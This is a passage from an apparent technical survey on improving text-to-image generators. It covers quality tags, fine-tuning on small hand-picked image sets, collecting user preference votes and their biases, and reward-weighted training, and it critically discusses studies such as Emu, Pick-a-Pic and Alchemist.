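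The design had a second flaw, at least in the examples the creator gives. "Score_8_up" appears only in captions that begin with "score_9", because images one grade lower are tagged "score_8", without "up". Even a model that had learned each tag separately would have associated "score_8_up" with only the top grade. A developer can find such mistakes before training by counting how often each tag occurs without the others.

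### A marker for disliked images

Tags like these describe images that people made. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, labelled a generator's own failures. They first trained a reward model, the Human Preference Score, on 20,205 choices by users of a Discord channel. They then applied it to DiffusionDB, a public collection of Stable Diffusion images, and looked for clear winners and losers among images with the same prompt. With $n$ images for a prompt, the best one entered the training set if

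$$\frac{e^{h^*}}{\sum_i e^{h_i}} > \frac{2}{n}$$

where $h_i$ is the score of image $i$ and $h^*$ the highest. Among four images, the winner thus needs more than half of the total. The same test with the signs of the scores reversed picked out the losers.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 37,572 preferred images and 21,108 non-preferred ones, mixed with about 200,000 real images to keep the model from drifting. They captioned the preferred and non-preferred images with their prompts, adding "Weird image." to the start of each non-preferred image's caption. They then used that phrase as the negative prompt when generating images.

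Five people compared the new model with the original on 100 prompts, and a majority preferred the new model's images for 72 of them. Most of the improvement was on images with obvious defects such as misplaced limbs, and pictures that were already good hardly changed. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that the original model could make better images but lacked any "awareness" of which ones people liked. Their test can't separate the marker's effect from the effect of training on the preferred images, because the new model had both.

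### How the labels fail

A model learns to associate a quality tag with everything that distinguishes high-scored images. If voters on an image board prefer explicit pictures, adding "masterpiece" to a prompt will make the results more explicit, as the model card *ANIMAGINE XL 3.0* warns. NovelAI's *Add Quality Tags Toggle* also warns that the tags may pull results towards anime characters. The effect should be strongest with short prompts, because they leave more for the tag to influence.

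Quality tags also affect style. NovelAI's *Tutorial* on art styles advises users to weaken the aesthetic tags or turn off the quality tags when they want a particular look, and DreamGen's *AniMuse Image Generation Guide* says such tags often help but can limit a model's artistic range. In *Pony scoring system concerns*, the user shiboishi complains that in Anima, a newer model with Pony-style tags, "score_9" overrides the requested artist's shading, while a lower score spoils the anatomy. This is one user's impression, but it is plausible, because if well-drawn hands and glossy shading occur together in the top grade, users can't request one without the other using a single tag. Scoring each quality separately would help, as long as the training images include well-drawn hands with flat shading.

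Quality tags help only users who know which ones a model was trained with. Without a tag, a prompt such as "girl on a beach" produces a mixture of all grades, and "score_9" does nothing useful in a model trained without it. NovelAI therefore adds tags to every prompt by default, without displaying them. The wording has changed with nearly every model, from "masterpiece, best quality" in the first version to "very aesthetic, masterpiece, no text" in the standard setting for V5. This is convenient, but many users won't realise that the hidden tags steer their images towards someone else's taste.

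Extreme settings are risky because the model may have seen few or no training images with those values. Pony has no tags below 4, so a negative prompt can't steer it away from the worst images. With several scores, a combination can be rare even if each value is common. If the top bin of each of *MIRO*'s seven scores held a tenth of the images and the scores were unrelated, only one image in ten million would be in the top bin for all seven. Real scores are correlated, so there are more such images than that. Even so, a version of the model trained partly on machine-written captions scored 68% on GenEval with every score at the maximum, and 75% with the aesthetic score lowered to 0.625 on a scale from 0 to 1. Testing a range of values can help developers choose a better default.

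### Tags, filters and reward training

The case for labelling images instead of filtering them is strong when the rejected images still contain something worth learning. Park and colleagues kept comics and low-quality images that others remove, and their model can draw in the style of Microsoft Paint when prompted. Tags let each user decide whether to ask for such images, a choice that filtering removes. Training on the poor images takes more computing time, which Pony's creator gives as the reason for stopping at score 4. Labels also don't correct a biased scorer. If a predictor gives most abstract paintings low scores, users who prompt for the highest grade will rarely see that style.

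Numeric and verbal labels remain in use. NovelAI's V5 still depends on them. *Cosmos 3* (2026), a family of models for robotics and other physical applications, is trained on structured captions with fields for lighting, aesthetics, resolution and aspect ratio. These captions include the image size, which SDXL received as a separate input.

Most general-purpose generators, however, have come to rely on reward training to correct the model's own mistakes and to improve images when the prompt doesn't specify quality. Tags do both jobs badly. Photographs rarely show a hand with six fingers, so a model can't learn from tagged photographs to avoid drawing one. Wu and colleagues labelled generated images instead, and later methods also train on the model's own output. Dufour and colleagues object in *MIRO* that reward training sets a single balance between looks and faithfulness to the prompt for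 everyone, whereas a model with score inputs lets each user choose. This choice is useful to people willing to adjust seven settings, but most people type a few words and expect a good picture.

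## Fine-tuning on small hand-picked image sets

A developer can make the top grade the model's default so that users don't need the tags. After pretraining, the developer trains the model further on excellent images only, with the same denoising loss. This is supervised fine-tuning. In *Emu*, Dai, Hou and colleagues (2023) call it quality tuning when its purpose is to improve how images look. The set can be small. Meta's image generator Emu was pretrained on 1.1 billion images and tuned on 2,000.

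### How Meta chose 2,000 images

Dai and colleagues started with billions of images. Automatic filters cut these to a few hundred million by removing images that were offensive, had low aesthetic scores, were covered in text or didn't match their captions. The team then filtered by size and shape, used a classifier to balance domains such as portraits, food and landscapes, and applied signals such as the number of likes, which left 200,000 images.

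People did the rest in two rounds. Generalist annotators cut the pool to 20,000, taking care not to lose good images. Specialists who knew the principles of photography then kept only the very best. For photographs, their guidelines asked for:

- a balanced composition with depth, following rules such as the rule of thirds
- light from an angle and balanced exposure
- vibrant colours and strong contrast, with no monochrome images
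- a detailed subject, complete within the frame, against an uncluttered but interesting background

The specialists also judged whether the image told a compelling story, whether a photographer could have taken it significantly better, and whether it was among the best they had ever seen of its subject. Dai and colleagues admit that these criteria are subjective and depend on culture. A great black-and-white portrait, for example, would not meet them. Dai and colleagues expect the method to work for other tastes too, and Krea later deliberately tuned FLUX.1 Krea to a different taste.

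Finally, the team captioned the 2,000 images by hand and enlarged those that were too small. They trained with batches of 64 images for at most 15,000 steps, so the model saw each image up to 480 times. They stopped while the loss was still falling because they had found that longer training on so few images narrowed the range of what the model could generate.

### What the tuning achieved

Five people judged which image in each pair looked better without seeing the prompt, and three judged which image matched the prompt better. The prompts came from PartiPrompts, a public test set, and from a collection that Meta based on real users' requests. The table gives Emu's wins and losses, and the remaining votes were ties.

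| Comparison | PartiPrompts | Users' requests |
|---|---|---|
| Looks, against the untuned model | 82.9% to 15.4% | 91.2% to 7.9% |
| Match with prompt, against the untuned model | 36.7% to 21.0% | 47.9% to 18.5% |
| Looks, against SDXL | 68.4% to 29.5% | 71.3% to 27.5% |

Dai and colleagues think the images matched their prompts better after tuning because the tuning captions were handwritten, whereas web captions are noisy. The photographs may not account for all of the gain in visual appeal, because the team also raised the noise offset from 0.02 to 0.1 during tuning. This offset changes the training noise in a way that helps a model produce high-contrast images, which Dai and colleagues say are more appealing. A fair test would therefore have included a model tuned with the new offset on ordinary images.

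Tuning on 100 images randomly chosen from the set produced 84% of the gain from tuning on all 2,000. The untuned model beat SDXL on visual appeal in 24.8% of comparisons. Tuning raised this to 60.3% with 100 images, 63.2% with 1,000, and 67.0% with all 2,000.

Dai and colleagues also used 2,000 images to tune a diffusion model that works directly on pixels and a masked transformer, which fills in missing pieces of an image instead of removing noise. Raters preferred images from the tuned version of each, both for how they looked and for how well they matched the prompt, so the effect doesn't depend on Emu's design.

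### Why a few thousand images can be enough

Dai and colleagues suggest that a well-trained model can already produce beautiful images but has no reason to do so consistently. One way to write this down is to treat the model's output for a prompt $c$ as a mixture of different kinds of picture, or modes:

$$p(x \mid c) = \sum_k \pi_k(c)\,p_k(x \mid c)$$

For "a dog in a park", one mode might be the blurred snapshot and another the professional portrait. The weight $\pi_k$ is the share of images in mode $k$, and $p_k$ describes what they look like. Learning all the $p_k$ takes an enormous number of images. If tuning mainly moves weight towards the portrait, the model only has to learn general lessons about light, colour and framing that apply to any subject. Results from LIMA, a language model tuned on 1,000 selected examples, had suggested something similar a few months earlier.

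The experiment with 100 images supports this account, because the improvement was large even though so few pictures can show only a small part of what the test prompts asked for. Experience with Krea 2 is also consistent with it. Lee and colleagues use a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning to strengthen text rendering and coverage of subjects, and report that this is typically the last point at which a model can acquire such abilities. Tuning on a small, highly aesthetic set then mainly improves how the images look, including by reducing the oversaturated colours and texture problems of earlier checkpoints.

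If tuning only selects from what the model already knows, it can't supply what pretraining failed to teach, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that Emu may still struggle with objects it didn't learn in pretraining. The greater worry is that tuning may make the model less likely to produce subjects or styles that it knows but the tuning set lacks, just as it does with bad snapshots. *Z-Image* (2025) describes the aim of this stage as narrowing the model's output and warns that rare concepts can disappear in the process. To prevent this, the team calculates how rare each training image's concepts are and shows the model under-represented ones more often.

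Fine-tuning can reduce variety even in familiar subjects. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, describes how longer tuning makes images sharper but more conventional, as they move towards the most frequent patterns in the set. Dai and colleagues report no loss of generality in Emu, but their test compared one image from each model at a time, so a model that drew every corgi in the same pose could still have won. Emu also beat SDXL on prompts for sketches, cartoons and other styles, but the raters who judged visual appeal didn't see the prompts, so a glossy photograph could have won even when the prompt asked for a sketch.

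### Alchemist: selection by a model's own signals

Few developers can pay specialists to search through tens of thousands of images. *Alchemist* (Startsev, Ustyuzhanin and colleagues, 2025) replaced most of that work with signals from inside a generator. The team, mostly at the Russian technology company Yandex, used conventional filters to reduce about 10 billion web images to 300 million. They then chose among these using cross-attention, the part of a generator that connects words in the prompt with regions of the image.

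They added a moderate amount of noise to each image and passed it through a diffusion model, together with a fixed list of keywords that included "complex", "aesthetic", "blurry" and "low quality". For every layer $l$ and keyword $m$, they measured the strength of the attention response, $N_{l,m}(x)$. They had also scored 1,000 images by hand and formed a better and a worse group. Comparing every better image with every worse one showed which combinations of layer and keyword responded more strongly to the better image most often. The final score adds up the responses for the best combinations, $\mathcal{K}$:

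$$f(x) = \sum_{(l,m)\in\mathcal{K}} N_{l,m}(x)$$

Startsev and colleagues kept the 3,350 highest-scoring images and used a model to recaption them in the style of moderately detailed user prompts. Their scoring method resembles LAION's aesthetic predictor but uses a generator's attention instead of CLIP's embedding. Human taste still determines the result through the 1,000 scored images and the choice of keywords.

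They tuned five Stable Diffusion models on this set. Three experts compared each with its untuned version on 500 prompts, and a majority vote decided the winner. The table shows how often each tuned model won. It also shows how many times each model was trained on each image, calculated from the published training settings.

| Model | Looks | Complexity | Match with prompt | Fewer defects | Passes over the set |
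|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | 64% | 78% | 53% | 47% | 119 |
| SD 2.1 | 69% | 81% | 57% | 56% | 179 |
| SDXL | 61% | 78% | 52% | 51% | 239 |
| SD 3.5 Medium | 57% | 67% | 51% | 50% | 955 |
| SD 3.5 Large | 62% | 72% | 49% | 41% | 478 |

The biggest gain was in complexity, meaning richness of detail, which the selection was designed to find. More detail isn't always an improvement. Someone who types "a white towel", one of the prompts, may not want an elaborate bathroom. Startsev and colleagues offer two explanations for the extra defects in SD 3.5 Large. More detail creates more opportunities for mistakes, and newer models may already have had some fine-tuning, which the new images partly undid.

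Their claim that tuning preserved variety rests mainly on looking at examples. A variant of FID improved for four of the models but worsened from 73.4 to 97.4 for SDXL.

Startsev and colleagues also tuned the same models on 3,350 LAION images with aesthetic scores of at least 6.5. The Alchemist versions won 56% to 60% of comparisons on looks and 72% to 78% on complexity. In another test, they replaced the attention score with conventional classifiers for quality and complexity. The results on looks were fairly close, with Alchemist winning 46% to 63% of comparisons, but it won 78% to 94% on match with the prompt. Startsev and colleagues think the classifiers' strict thresholds had skewed the set's content. If so, a developer who checked only looks could have missed that the set badly damaged the models' ability to follow prompts.

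Larger sets of about 7,000 and 19,000 images, chosen with lower thresholds, gave worse-looking results on all five models. This is consistent with Meta's finding that 2,000 images worked better than 100, because the two studies varied set size differently. Dai and colleagues drew their smaller sets at random from the same 2,000 images, so the quality stayed constant, while Startsev and colleagues had to accept lower-scoring images to get more of them. Adding images helps a little if they are as good as the ones already chosen, but makes the results worse if they are weaker.

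### One mixed set or several merged models

Many recent developers fine-tune on a single set that covers all subjects. Alibaba's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes strict filtering and manual selection from diverse categories. To protect the model's knowledge of the world, it uses a low learning rate of $10^{-5}$, which limits how far each step changes the weights. *Wan-Image* (2026) describes training for 13,000 steps on images selected by people or strong models. *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* (2026) describes a less labor-intensive version of Meta's selection, in which vision-language models filter out images with visible defects or poor captions before people check the rest. The developers also balance the categories so that the model doesn't overfit to one domain.

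Fine-tuning on a single hand-picked set didn't work for every developer. For *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025), a family of image and video generators, annotators and then visual arts experts selected images from a pool of about 10 million. Their criteria resembled Meta's, with additions such as the position of the horizon and a natural look that didn't suggest AI. Strict rules yielded 45,000 images, and relaxed rules yielded 153,000. When the developers tuned the whole model on the full set, its pictures still didn't look like photographs, it followed prompts less well, and its spelling got worse.

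They therefore tuned separate copies on domains such as animals, food, interiors and people, and averaged the weights. With $\theta_0$ for the pretrained weights and $\theta_k$ for the copy tuned on domain $k$, the merged model is

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \sum_k w_k\,(\theta_k - \theta_0), \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

Averaging needs no further training, and the averaged model runs as fast as a single model. In comparisons by the Kandinsky team, equal weights $w_k$, or weights proportional to the square root of each domain's size, worked better than weights proportional to size. Dividing each domain into two to nine smaller ones gave the best images.

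The formula suggests why merging might limit overfitting. If all nine copies learn to improve the lighting, the average keeps that change in full, but if only one memorises a photograph, equal weighting reduces its change to a ninth. *Diffusion Soup* (2024) offers some support. It reports that averaged models beat both the individual models they were made from and a model trained on all the data together, and that averaging can help avoid memorised images.

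Merging also weakens useful changes that conflict, for example if portraits need softer contrast and architecture needs harder contrast. Lee and colleagues built Krea 2's general model by merging checkpoints tuned on separate visual domains, and found diminishing returns from merging late in the pipeline because the improvements began to conflict. A single balanced set is simpler and has worked for several large models, so it makes sense to try that first. Training separate copies becomes worthwhile when improving one domain keeps making another worse.

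### Photographs only, or generated images too

Images generated by another model are easy to obtain and can show things that photographers rarely capture. *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) recommends making them a moderate share of the data for sharper detail, controlled layouts and rare concepts. However, the fine-tuned model may also pick up the other model's tendencies.

According to Meituan's *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025), the developers removed generated images from pretraining because even a small fraction gave the output a "plastic" or "greasy" texture. For tuning, however, they mixed photographs with generated images, after experts had rejected any with distortions or an unreal look. They explain that the generated images' consistent style helps the model settle quickly on what people prefer. It also narrows the model's range of styles, which makes this approach a poor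 choice for developers who want variety.

*MONET* reports a controlled pretraining experiment in which six models learned from mixes of ImageNet photographs and generated images, with the generated share ranging from 0% to 100%. Adding generated images improved the match between text and image, but relying on them heavily reduced variety. Replacing a quarter of an entirely generated set with photographs restored much of that variety. The safe share of generated images may be different for fine-tuning, which uses a much smaller set and comes last in training.

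### When to stop

The training loss is no guide, since it keeps falling while the model memorises the set. Automatic measures help less than they did in pretraining. The LongCat-Image developers tracked aesthetic scores, match with the prompt and spelling throughout, and found that these became much less sensitive in the later stages. Someone has to look at images from saved checkpoints, using the same prompts and starting noise each time. Signs of overtraining include:

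- different starting noise leads to almost the same composition
- recognisable copies of tuning images appear
- a rare animal or object turns into a more common one
- spelling or counting gets worse than in the untuned model
- requests for sketches or plain objects produce polished, crowded photographs

Startsev and colleagues selected checkpoints by a rule that other developers can copy. They tried several learning rates and training lengths, and had people compare the results on 128 validation prompts. Where possible, they then chose the checkpoint with the best looks and complexity among those with no statistically significant worsening in prompt match or defects. The best training length ranged from 5,000 steps for SD 1.5 to 40,000 for SD 3.5 Medium, so a length taken from another model is only a starting point.

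With 128 prompts, the rule can detect only large losses. If there are no ties, the tuned model's win rate has to fall to about 41% before the difference is significant at the 5% level. A model that is slightly worse at following prompts and wins 45% of the time would usually pass. Detecting a loss of that size reliably takes several hundred prompts or more. These should include rare subjects, lettering and unfashionable styles, because an average over ordinary requests can hide a severe decline in any of them.

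## Collecting preferences from people who use image generators

A hand-picked tuning set contains only good images, so a developer can't use it to learn what people dislike in the generator's own output. For that, people have to judge images the generator made. The best judges are usually the users who typed the prompts, because they know what they wanted.

### What each kind of feedback shows

| Feedback | What it shows | What stays unclear |
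|---|---|---|
| Paid annotators' ratings | Quality by written criteria, on any prompts the developer chooses | What the author of the prompt had in mind |
| Choices between images in an app | Which image the author of the prompt prefers | The reason, and whether either image was good |
| Upscaling or downloading | The user had some use for the image | Whether the other images were worse |
| Regenerating or deleting | The user wanted a different image | Whether the first one failed or the user was just curious |
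| Downvotes and bug reports | That an image failed, and sometimes how | How common the failure is |
| Votes in a blind public arena | Which of two unnamed models' images a visitor prefers | Whether the visitor would have used either |

Paid annotators are the easiest to direct, for example towards prompts for images that contain text. ImageReward, an early reward model, was trained on 136,892 comparisons by crowd workers. Its developers gave the workers written criteria because crowd workers have no personal reason to prefer one image over another, as *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) explains.

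People who use an image app have their own reason to rate its images, though many apps add an incentive. Thoukydidis and hlky (2023), in *COLLABORATION BETWEEN LAION AND THE STABLE HORDE*, describe a free, volunteer-run image service that gave users priority in the queue if they rated images from 1 to 10. Users could also pick the best image from a set.

Developers can record user actions such as upscaling for free, but people take these actions for many reasons. Someone may download a picture because it is absurd, or regenerate one they like to get more like it. Before training on these actions, a developer can ask a sample of users to choose between the same images and check how often the choices match the actions.

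*FERGI* (Feng, Ma and de Sa, 2023) tested a more unusual signal, the user's facial expression on seeing an image. Activity in several facial muscle groups correlated strongly with users' ratings, and adding a score based on expressions to existing reward models brought them closer to people's preferences.

Bug reports are most useful for defects because the user can name the fault, such as a hand with six fingers. A developer who knows only that an image lost a comparison has to guess why. However, most users never file a bug report, so the number of reports is a poor measure of how often a fault occurs.

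### Pick-a-Pic and PickScore

In 2023, companies owned most large collections of users' choices. Kirstain and colleagues built a web app to create a public collection. A user typed a prompt, received two images, and picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one and the user chose again, continuing until they changed the prompt. In a pilot, this format led to more engagement and better agreement between raters than showing four images or leaving out ties.

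Kirstain and colleagues did not pay the users of their app, relying instead on people's wish to make pictures. They recruited users through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. Users had to log in with a Gmail or Discord account and could make at most 1,000 choices, a limit the team later raised. The team banned people who generated sexual or otherwise unsuitable images, ran several copies of the app at once, or made choices implausibly fast. It also blocked prompts containing phrases from a list.

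By the time of the paper, 6,394 users had made 968,965 choices on 66,798 prompts. The experiments used a filtered, earlier version with 583,747 training examples from 4,375 users, or about 133 per user. The validation and test sets had 500 examples each, with a different prompt and user for every example.

Kirstain and colleagues used the training examples to fine-tune a CLIP model into the reward model PickScore. It turns the prompt $c$ and the image $x$ into vectors and multiplies them:

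$$s(c, x) = T\,E_{\text{txt}}(c)\cdot E_{\text{img}}(x)$$

$T$ sets the scale. Training fits the Bradley-Terry probability to the user's choice, with a tie counting as half a win for each image. Examples from frequently repeated prompts count for less, so a few prompts don't dominate. Training took less than an hour on eight A100 GPUs.

The table shows how well different predictors matched users' choices on the test set. A predictor gets half a point when either its prediction or the user's answer is a tie, but not both, which is why random guessing scores above 50%.

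| Predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PickScore | 70.5% |
| People other than the user | 68.0% |
| Human Preference Score | 66.7% |
| ImageReward | 61.1% |
| CLIP without this training | 60.8% |
| LAION's aesthetic predictor | 56.8% |
| Random guessing | 56.8% |

Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's result "superhuman", which is too strong. The people it beat were the team's friends and colleagues, who didn't know what the user had intended. With 500 examples, each accuracy also has a sampling error of about two percentage points, so the lead of 2.5 points could be due to chance. The more important result is that people who see the prompt and both images still often fail to guess the user's choice, partly because the prompt leaves out much of what the user wants and partly, no doubt, because some choices are arbitrary.

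The aesthetic predictor did no better than chance. A score that can separate good photographs from thumbnails on the web may be useless for choosing between two images generated from the same prompt.

PickScore's lead over ImageReward doesn't prove that users' choices are better training data than crowd workers' judgments. The test set came from PickScore's own app, which gave it an advantage, and Kirstain and colleagues point out that the two models also differ in design and amount of data.

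PickScore was also better than its rivals at ranking whole generators. On about 14,000 choices between images from 45 combinations of model and guidance setting, its Elo ratings correlated at 0.79 with those from users' votes, compared with 0.67 for the Human Preference Score and 0.49 for ImageReward. PickScore could also improve a generator's output without further training, by choosing the best of 100 images for a prompt. People preferred its choice to an ordinary single image 71% of the time.

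### Midjourney's rating pages

The image-generation company Midjourney has asked its users for ratings before several major releases. Geeky Gadgets quotes the company's request for paying members to rate pairs of images for V6, which came out in December 2023.

Midjourney rewarded raters with free computing time, then stopped because of automation and abuse. Midjourney's *Halting free-gpu rewards* puts these at "perhaps as much as 50%" but doesn't specify whether it means a share of raters, ratings or free hours. The reward was back by mid-2024. Midjourney's *New Style Refs and the return of free GPU hours* offers one hour a day to each of the 2,000 most active raters and threatens to ban people who use bots or press buttons at random. Such checks are necessary because rewarding volume encourages people to click quickly.

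Midjourney's *Complete Tasks* describes a different use for each kind of rating. Picking favourites from a grid builds the user's personal profile, voting on the Explore page decides what other visitors see, and choosing between two images before a release helps "fine-tune and calibrate the new model".

For V8, whose first public version appeared in March 2026, Midjourney ran four rounds with different images:

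- The first round showed images that were deliberately plain or even bad. Midjourney's *V8 Rating Party!* calls labelling "junk" a very important part of the process.
- The second lasted a day and used prompts that asked for text.
- The third was for learning what is "good", according to Midjourney's *V8 Rating Party*.
- The final round showed strongly different styles to calibrate personalization.

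Midjourney later asked users to rate images at full 2K resolution for the first time, to tune V8.1 and V8.2. In *Version 8.2*, the company thanks users whose ratings made the update possible.

These statements come from Midjourney itself and don't specify the training method. The company may train a reward model, fine-tune on the preferred images, or do both. If it trains a reward model, starting with bad images makes sense, because a generator in training will produce some bad images and the reward model has to score them correctly.

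The idea that Midjourney also learns from upscaling comes from outside the company. In April 2023, the AI researcher Jim Fan guessed that Midjourney was running reinforcement learning on a massive scale, with upscaled images as the preferred ones (Fan, 2023). He argued that ignoring this signal would be a huge waste. His argument is a good reason to expect the practice, but it is not evidence that Midjourney did this.

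The pseudonymous writer gwern criticised the rating system after making 5,445 comparisons for a personal profile, and thought that those beyond the first 400 or so had achieved little. Many pairs contrasted pictures that differed in every respect, such as a photograph of a swimsuit model and an abstract painting, so a choice gave little indication of which difference mattered. Others were too easy to predict. If the system already expects one image to win with probability $p$, the answer supplies on average

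$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. This is 1 bit at $p=0.5$ but only 0.29 bits at $p=0.95$, so one uncertain comparison can be worth more than three predictable ones. gwern therefore recommends similar images that differ mainly in style, chosen where the system is unsure of the answer.

The formula gives an upper limit on how much the system learns about taste. A user who finds two images equally good may choose at random, and that answer still carries 1 bit even though it reveals nothing about what the user likes. A general reward model also needs some easy comparisons so that it can recognise obvious failures.

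### Five million votes from a public arena

Public arenas attract people who want to compare models. *Image Generators in the Arena* describes one from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, where visitors could see a personal leaderboard after 30 votes. Voters aren't told which model made each image, so famous names don't sway the result, and the developer gets comparisons between many generators.

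*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model trained on about 5 million votes from Arena, another public leaderboard. The votes cover more than 100 models and run from April 16, 2025 to June 7, 2026. Before training, the team removed careless voters and poor prompts. The reward model consists of Qwen3.6-27B, a vision-language model with 27 billion parameters, and an added layer that turns the model's internal summary of a prompt and image into one score. The team trained it with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, in a single pass over the data.

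To see how much the number of votes mattered, Ban and colleagues saved the reward model at several points during this pass. They used each saved version, together with checklist rewards for following the prompt, to train the open generator FLUX.2-dev. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a vision-language model, then compared images from each trained generator with images from the original FLUX.2-dev on 1,000 prompts from Arena. The middle column is calculated from the published batch size of about 1,000 pairs.

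| Preference pairs | Updates to the reward model | Generator's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 | 0.537 |
| 100,000 | about 100 | 0.607 |
| 500,000 | about 500 | 0.611 |
| Full set, 5 to 5.6 million | about 5,000 | 0.642 |

Scores rose with the number of votes, but most of the improvement came early. The first version had received only about ten updates, so its low score doesn't show what repeated training on the same 10,000 votes could achieve. The step from 100,000 to 500,000 is far too small to interpret. The 95% interval for the full set runs from 0.617 to 0.666 and reflects only the choice of test prompts. Ban and colleagues trained with a single random seed, so another run could have given a different result, and the last step of 0.031 may be partly due to chance.

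The benefit of the larger collection also depends on the judge. The generator trained with the full Arena reward scored 0.642 with Gemini as judge, against 0.581 for one trained by the same recipe with PickScore. With GPT-5.4 as judge, the Arena generator scored 0.561 and the PickScore generator 0.611. PickScore is a much smaller model, trained on about a tenth as many choices, collected in 2023. Five million newer votes may still be better, but this comparison doesn't establish that.

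People voted on the trained generator on Arena's live leaderboard, where it scored 1,190 points to the original's 1,133. At that difference, it would be expected to win about 58% of votes against the original. This is better evidence that the recipe works than an automatic judge's verdict, though it doesn't test the effect of the number of votes.

All six authors list an affiliation with Arena Intelligence, which runs the leaderboard. The company supplied the training votes, ran the human test, and has an interest in showing that its data are valuable. They announced the release of 1,000 training prompts, but outsiders would need the votes to repeat the scaling experiment.

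### Biases in the votes and how to correct them

Some voters favour the image on one side, and others press the same key repeatedly to finish sooner. If the software assigns sides at random, the left image should win about half the time, and a clear departure from that reveals the bias. Random sides keep it from favouring any one model but leave noise in the votes. A developer can remove some of this noise by adding a term for the side to the Bradley-Terry formula:

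$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B + b)$$

Here $A$ is the image on the left. If equally good images win 55% of the time on that side, $b$ is about 0.2. The developer fits $b$ together with the scores, then leaves it out when scoring images. Position bias is harder to separate from image quality in Pick-a-Pic, because the app keeps the winning image and replaces the loser, so an image's position depends on earlier votes. Automatic judges can have the same bias. Ban and colleagues had their judge compare every pair in both orders and counted half a win when its verdict changed with the order.

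The voters aren't a random sample of the public. Pick-a-Pic recruited on social media, and its example prompts include Darth Vader and a ninja teddy bear. Midjourney's raters before V6 were paying customers. A developer can detect a skew by counting votes per person and comparing the reward model's scores for different styles. *HPSv3* (2025) reports that an aesthetic model from the open-source community strongly favoured oil paintings, and its developers retrained the model on their own data.

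Limiting votes per person, or giving the heaviest voters less weight, keeps a few enthusiasts from dominating the results. People who never visit the app still cast no votes, so the developer has to recruit them separately.

Quick votes favour striking images. Pick-a-Pic's users usually preferred images generated with a guidance scale of 9 to those with a scale of 3, and stronger guidance tends to make images more vivid. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore sometimes chose the more attractive image even when it matched the prompt less well. In a run by Ban and colleagues that used only the Arena reward, the generator's images followed the prompts less closely as training continued but stayed at least as attractive. When rating images, gwern had to resist picking glossy but unoriginal ones, especially late in a long session.

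The wording of the question can add to this problem. Midjourney's *V8 Rating Party! (Round 2)* asked which image was more beautiful even in its round on lettering, so an attractive sign with a spelling mistake could win. Asking separate questions, as Esser and colleagues did, would avoid this. Developers can also shorten sessions and check whether the fastest votes favour brighter or more saturated images than slower votes on similar pairs do. Ban and colleagues varied the brightness, contrast and saturation of their training images by at most 5% to make the reward model less sensitive to these properties, but these changes were too small to offset a strong taste for vivid colour.

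Users can choose only among the images they see. If every generator in an app draws the same glossy portrait, users cannot vote for a rough pencil sketch. Frequent ties and skips may mean that both images are poor or that they are too similar. Users may also learn to write prompts that a model handles well, which further hides its weaknesses.

A developer can give voters a wider choice of images by using several models and guidance settings, as Pick-a-Pic did. The developer can also mix in photographs or artworks, offer a "both are bad" button, and collect new votes whenever the generator changes. Pick-a-Pic's images came from models such as Stable Diffusion 2.1, so its votes contain little information about the subtler faults of 2026 generators.

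### Consent and privacy

Pick-a-Pic's users explicitly agreed that their interactions would become part of a public dataset, and Kirstain and colleagues replaced the users' identities with anonymous IDs. The Stable Horde also let users choose whether to share images for its dataset.

Midjourney's *Privacy Policy* is broader. It lists prompts, usage data and survey responses among the information that can identify a person, and permits their use "to provide, maintain, and improve our Service". Usage data presumably include upscales and downloads, and "improve" is broad enough to cover training. The policy seems to permit what Fan suspected, but it isn't evidence that Midjourney does it. If it does, people who upscale an image may not know that they are helping to train a model, unlike those who rate images before a release.

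Anonymous IDs offer limited protection because they still link all of a person's prompts and choices. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses these IDs to model the tastes of each of Pick-a-Pic's 631 most active users. Prompts can also contain names or private fantasies, so a developer who plans to publish votes should screen the text as well as remove account names.

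## Reward-weighted training and rejection sampling

The simplest way to train a generator on people's judgments is to keep the denoising loss and change only how much each image counts. The developer samples images from the generator, scores them with a reward model, and trains the generator on them, either giving higher-scoring images more weight or leaving out the low-scoring ones.

### The first experiment with Stable Diffusion

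*Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2023) aimed to make Stable Diffusion 1.5 follow prompts about count, colour and background. The researchers combined 25 objects with six numbers, nine colours and eight backgrounds to get 2,774 prompts, such as "Two blue dogs in the forest", and generated 27,528 images. Two people marked each image "good" or "bad" depending on whether it matched the prompt. The raters approved 70% of images for colour prompts but only 34% for counting prompts.

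The team then trained a reward model to predict these labels from the CLIP embeddings of the image and the prompt. For each good image, they also trained it to distinguish the real prompt, such as "red dog", from altered versions, such as "blue dog" and "green dog". This extra task made the model more accurate. On prompts with new objects, it matched people's choices between two images about 80% of the time.

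Finally, they trained the generator with this loss:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\big[-r(x,c)\,\log p_\theta(x \mid c)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pretraining}}\big[-\log p_\theta(x \mid c)\big]$$

The term $-\log p_\theta(x \mid c)$ is small when the model is likely to generate image $x$ for prompt $c$. Diffusion models can't compute it efficiently, so training uses the denoising loss instead. The reward $r$ lies between 0 and 1, and an image with a reward of 0.9 counts nine times as much as one with 0.1. The second term, with weight $\lambda$, is the ordinary loss on real images and keeps the model from drifting.

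The generated images consisted of 23,000 with human labels and 16,000 that only the reward model had scored. The real images were the 625,000 in LAION with aesthetic scores of at least 6.5. Training ran for 10,000 updates with 256 generated and 256 real images in each, so it used each generated image about 66 times.

Nine raters compared the tuned model with the original on 120 prompts, half of them about objects absent from the labelled data. For 50% of the prompts, at least seven raters thought the tuned model's images matched the text better. Image quality fell slightly. At least seven raters rated the original's images higher in quality for 15% of the prompts, and the tuned model's for 10%.

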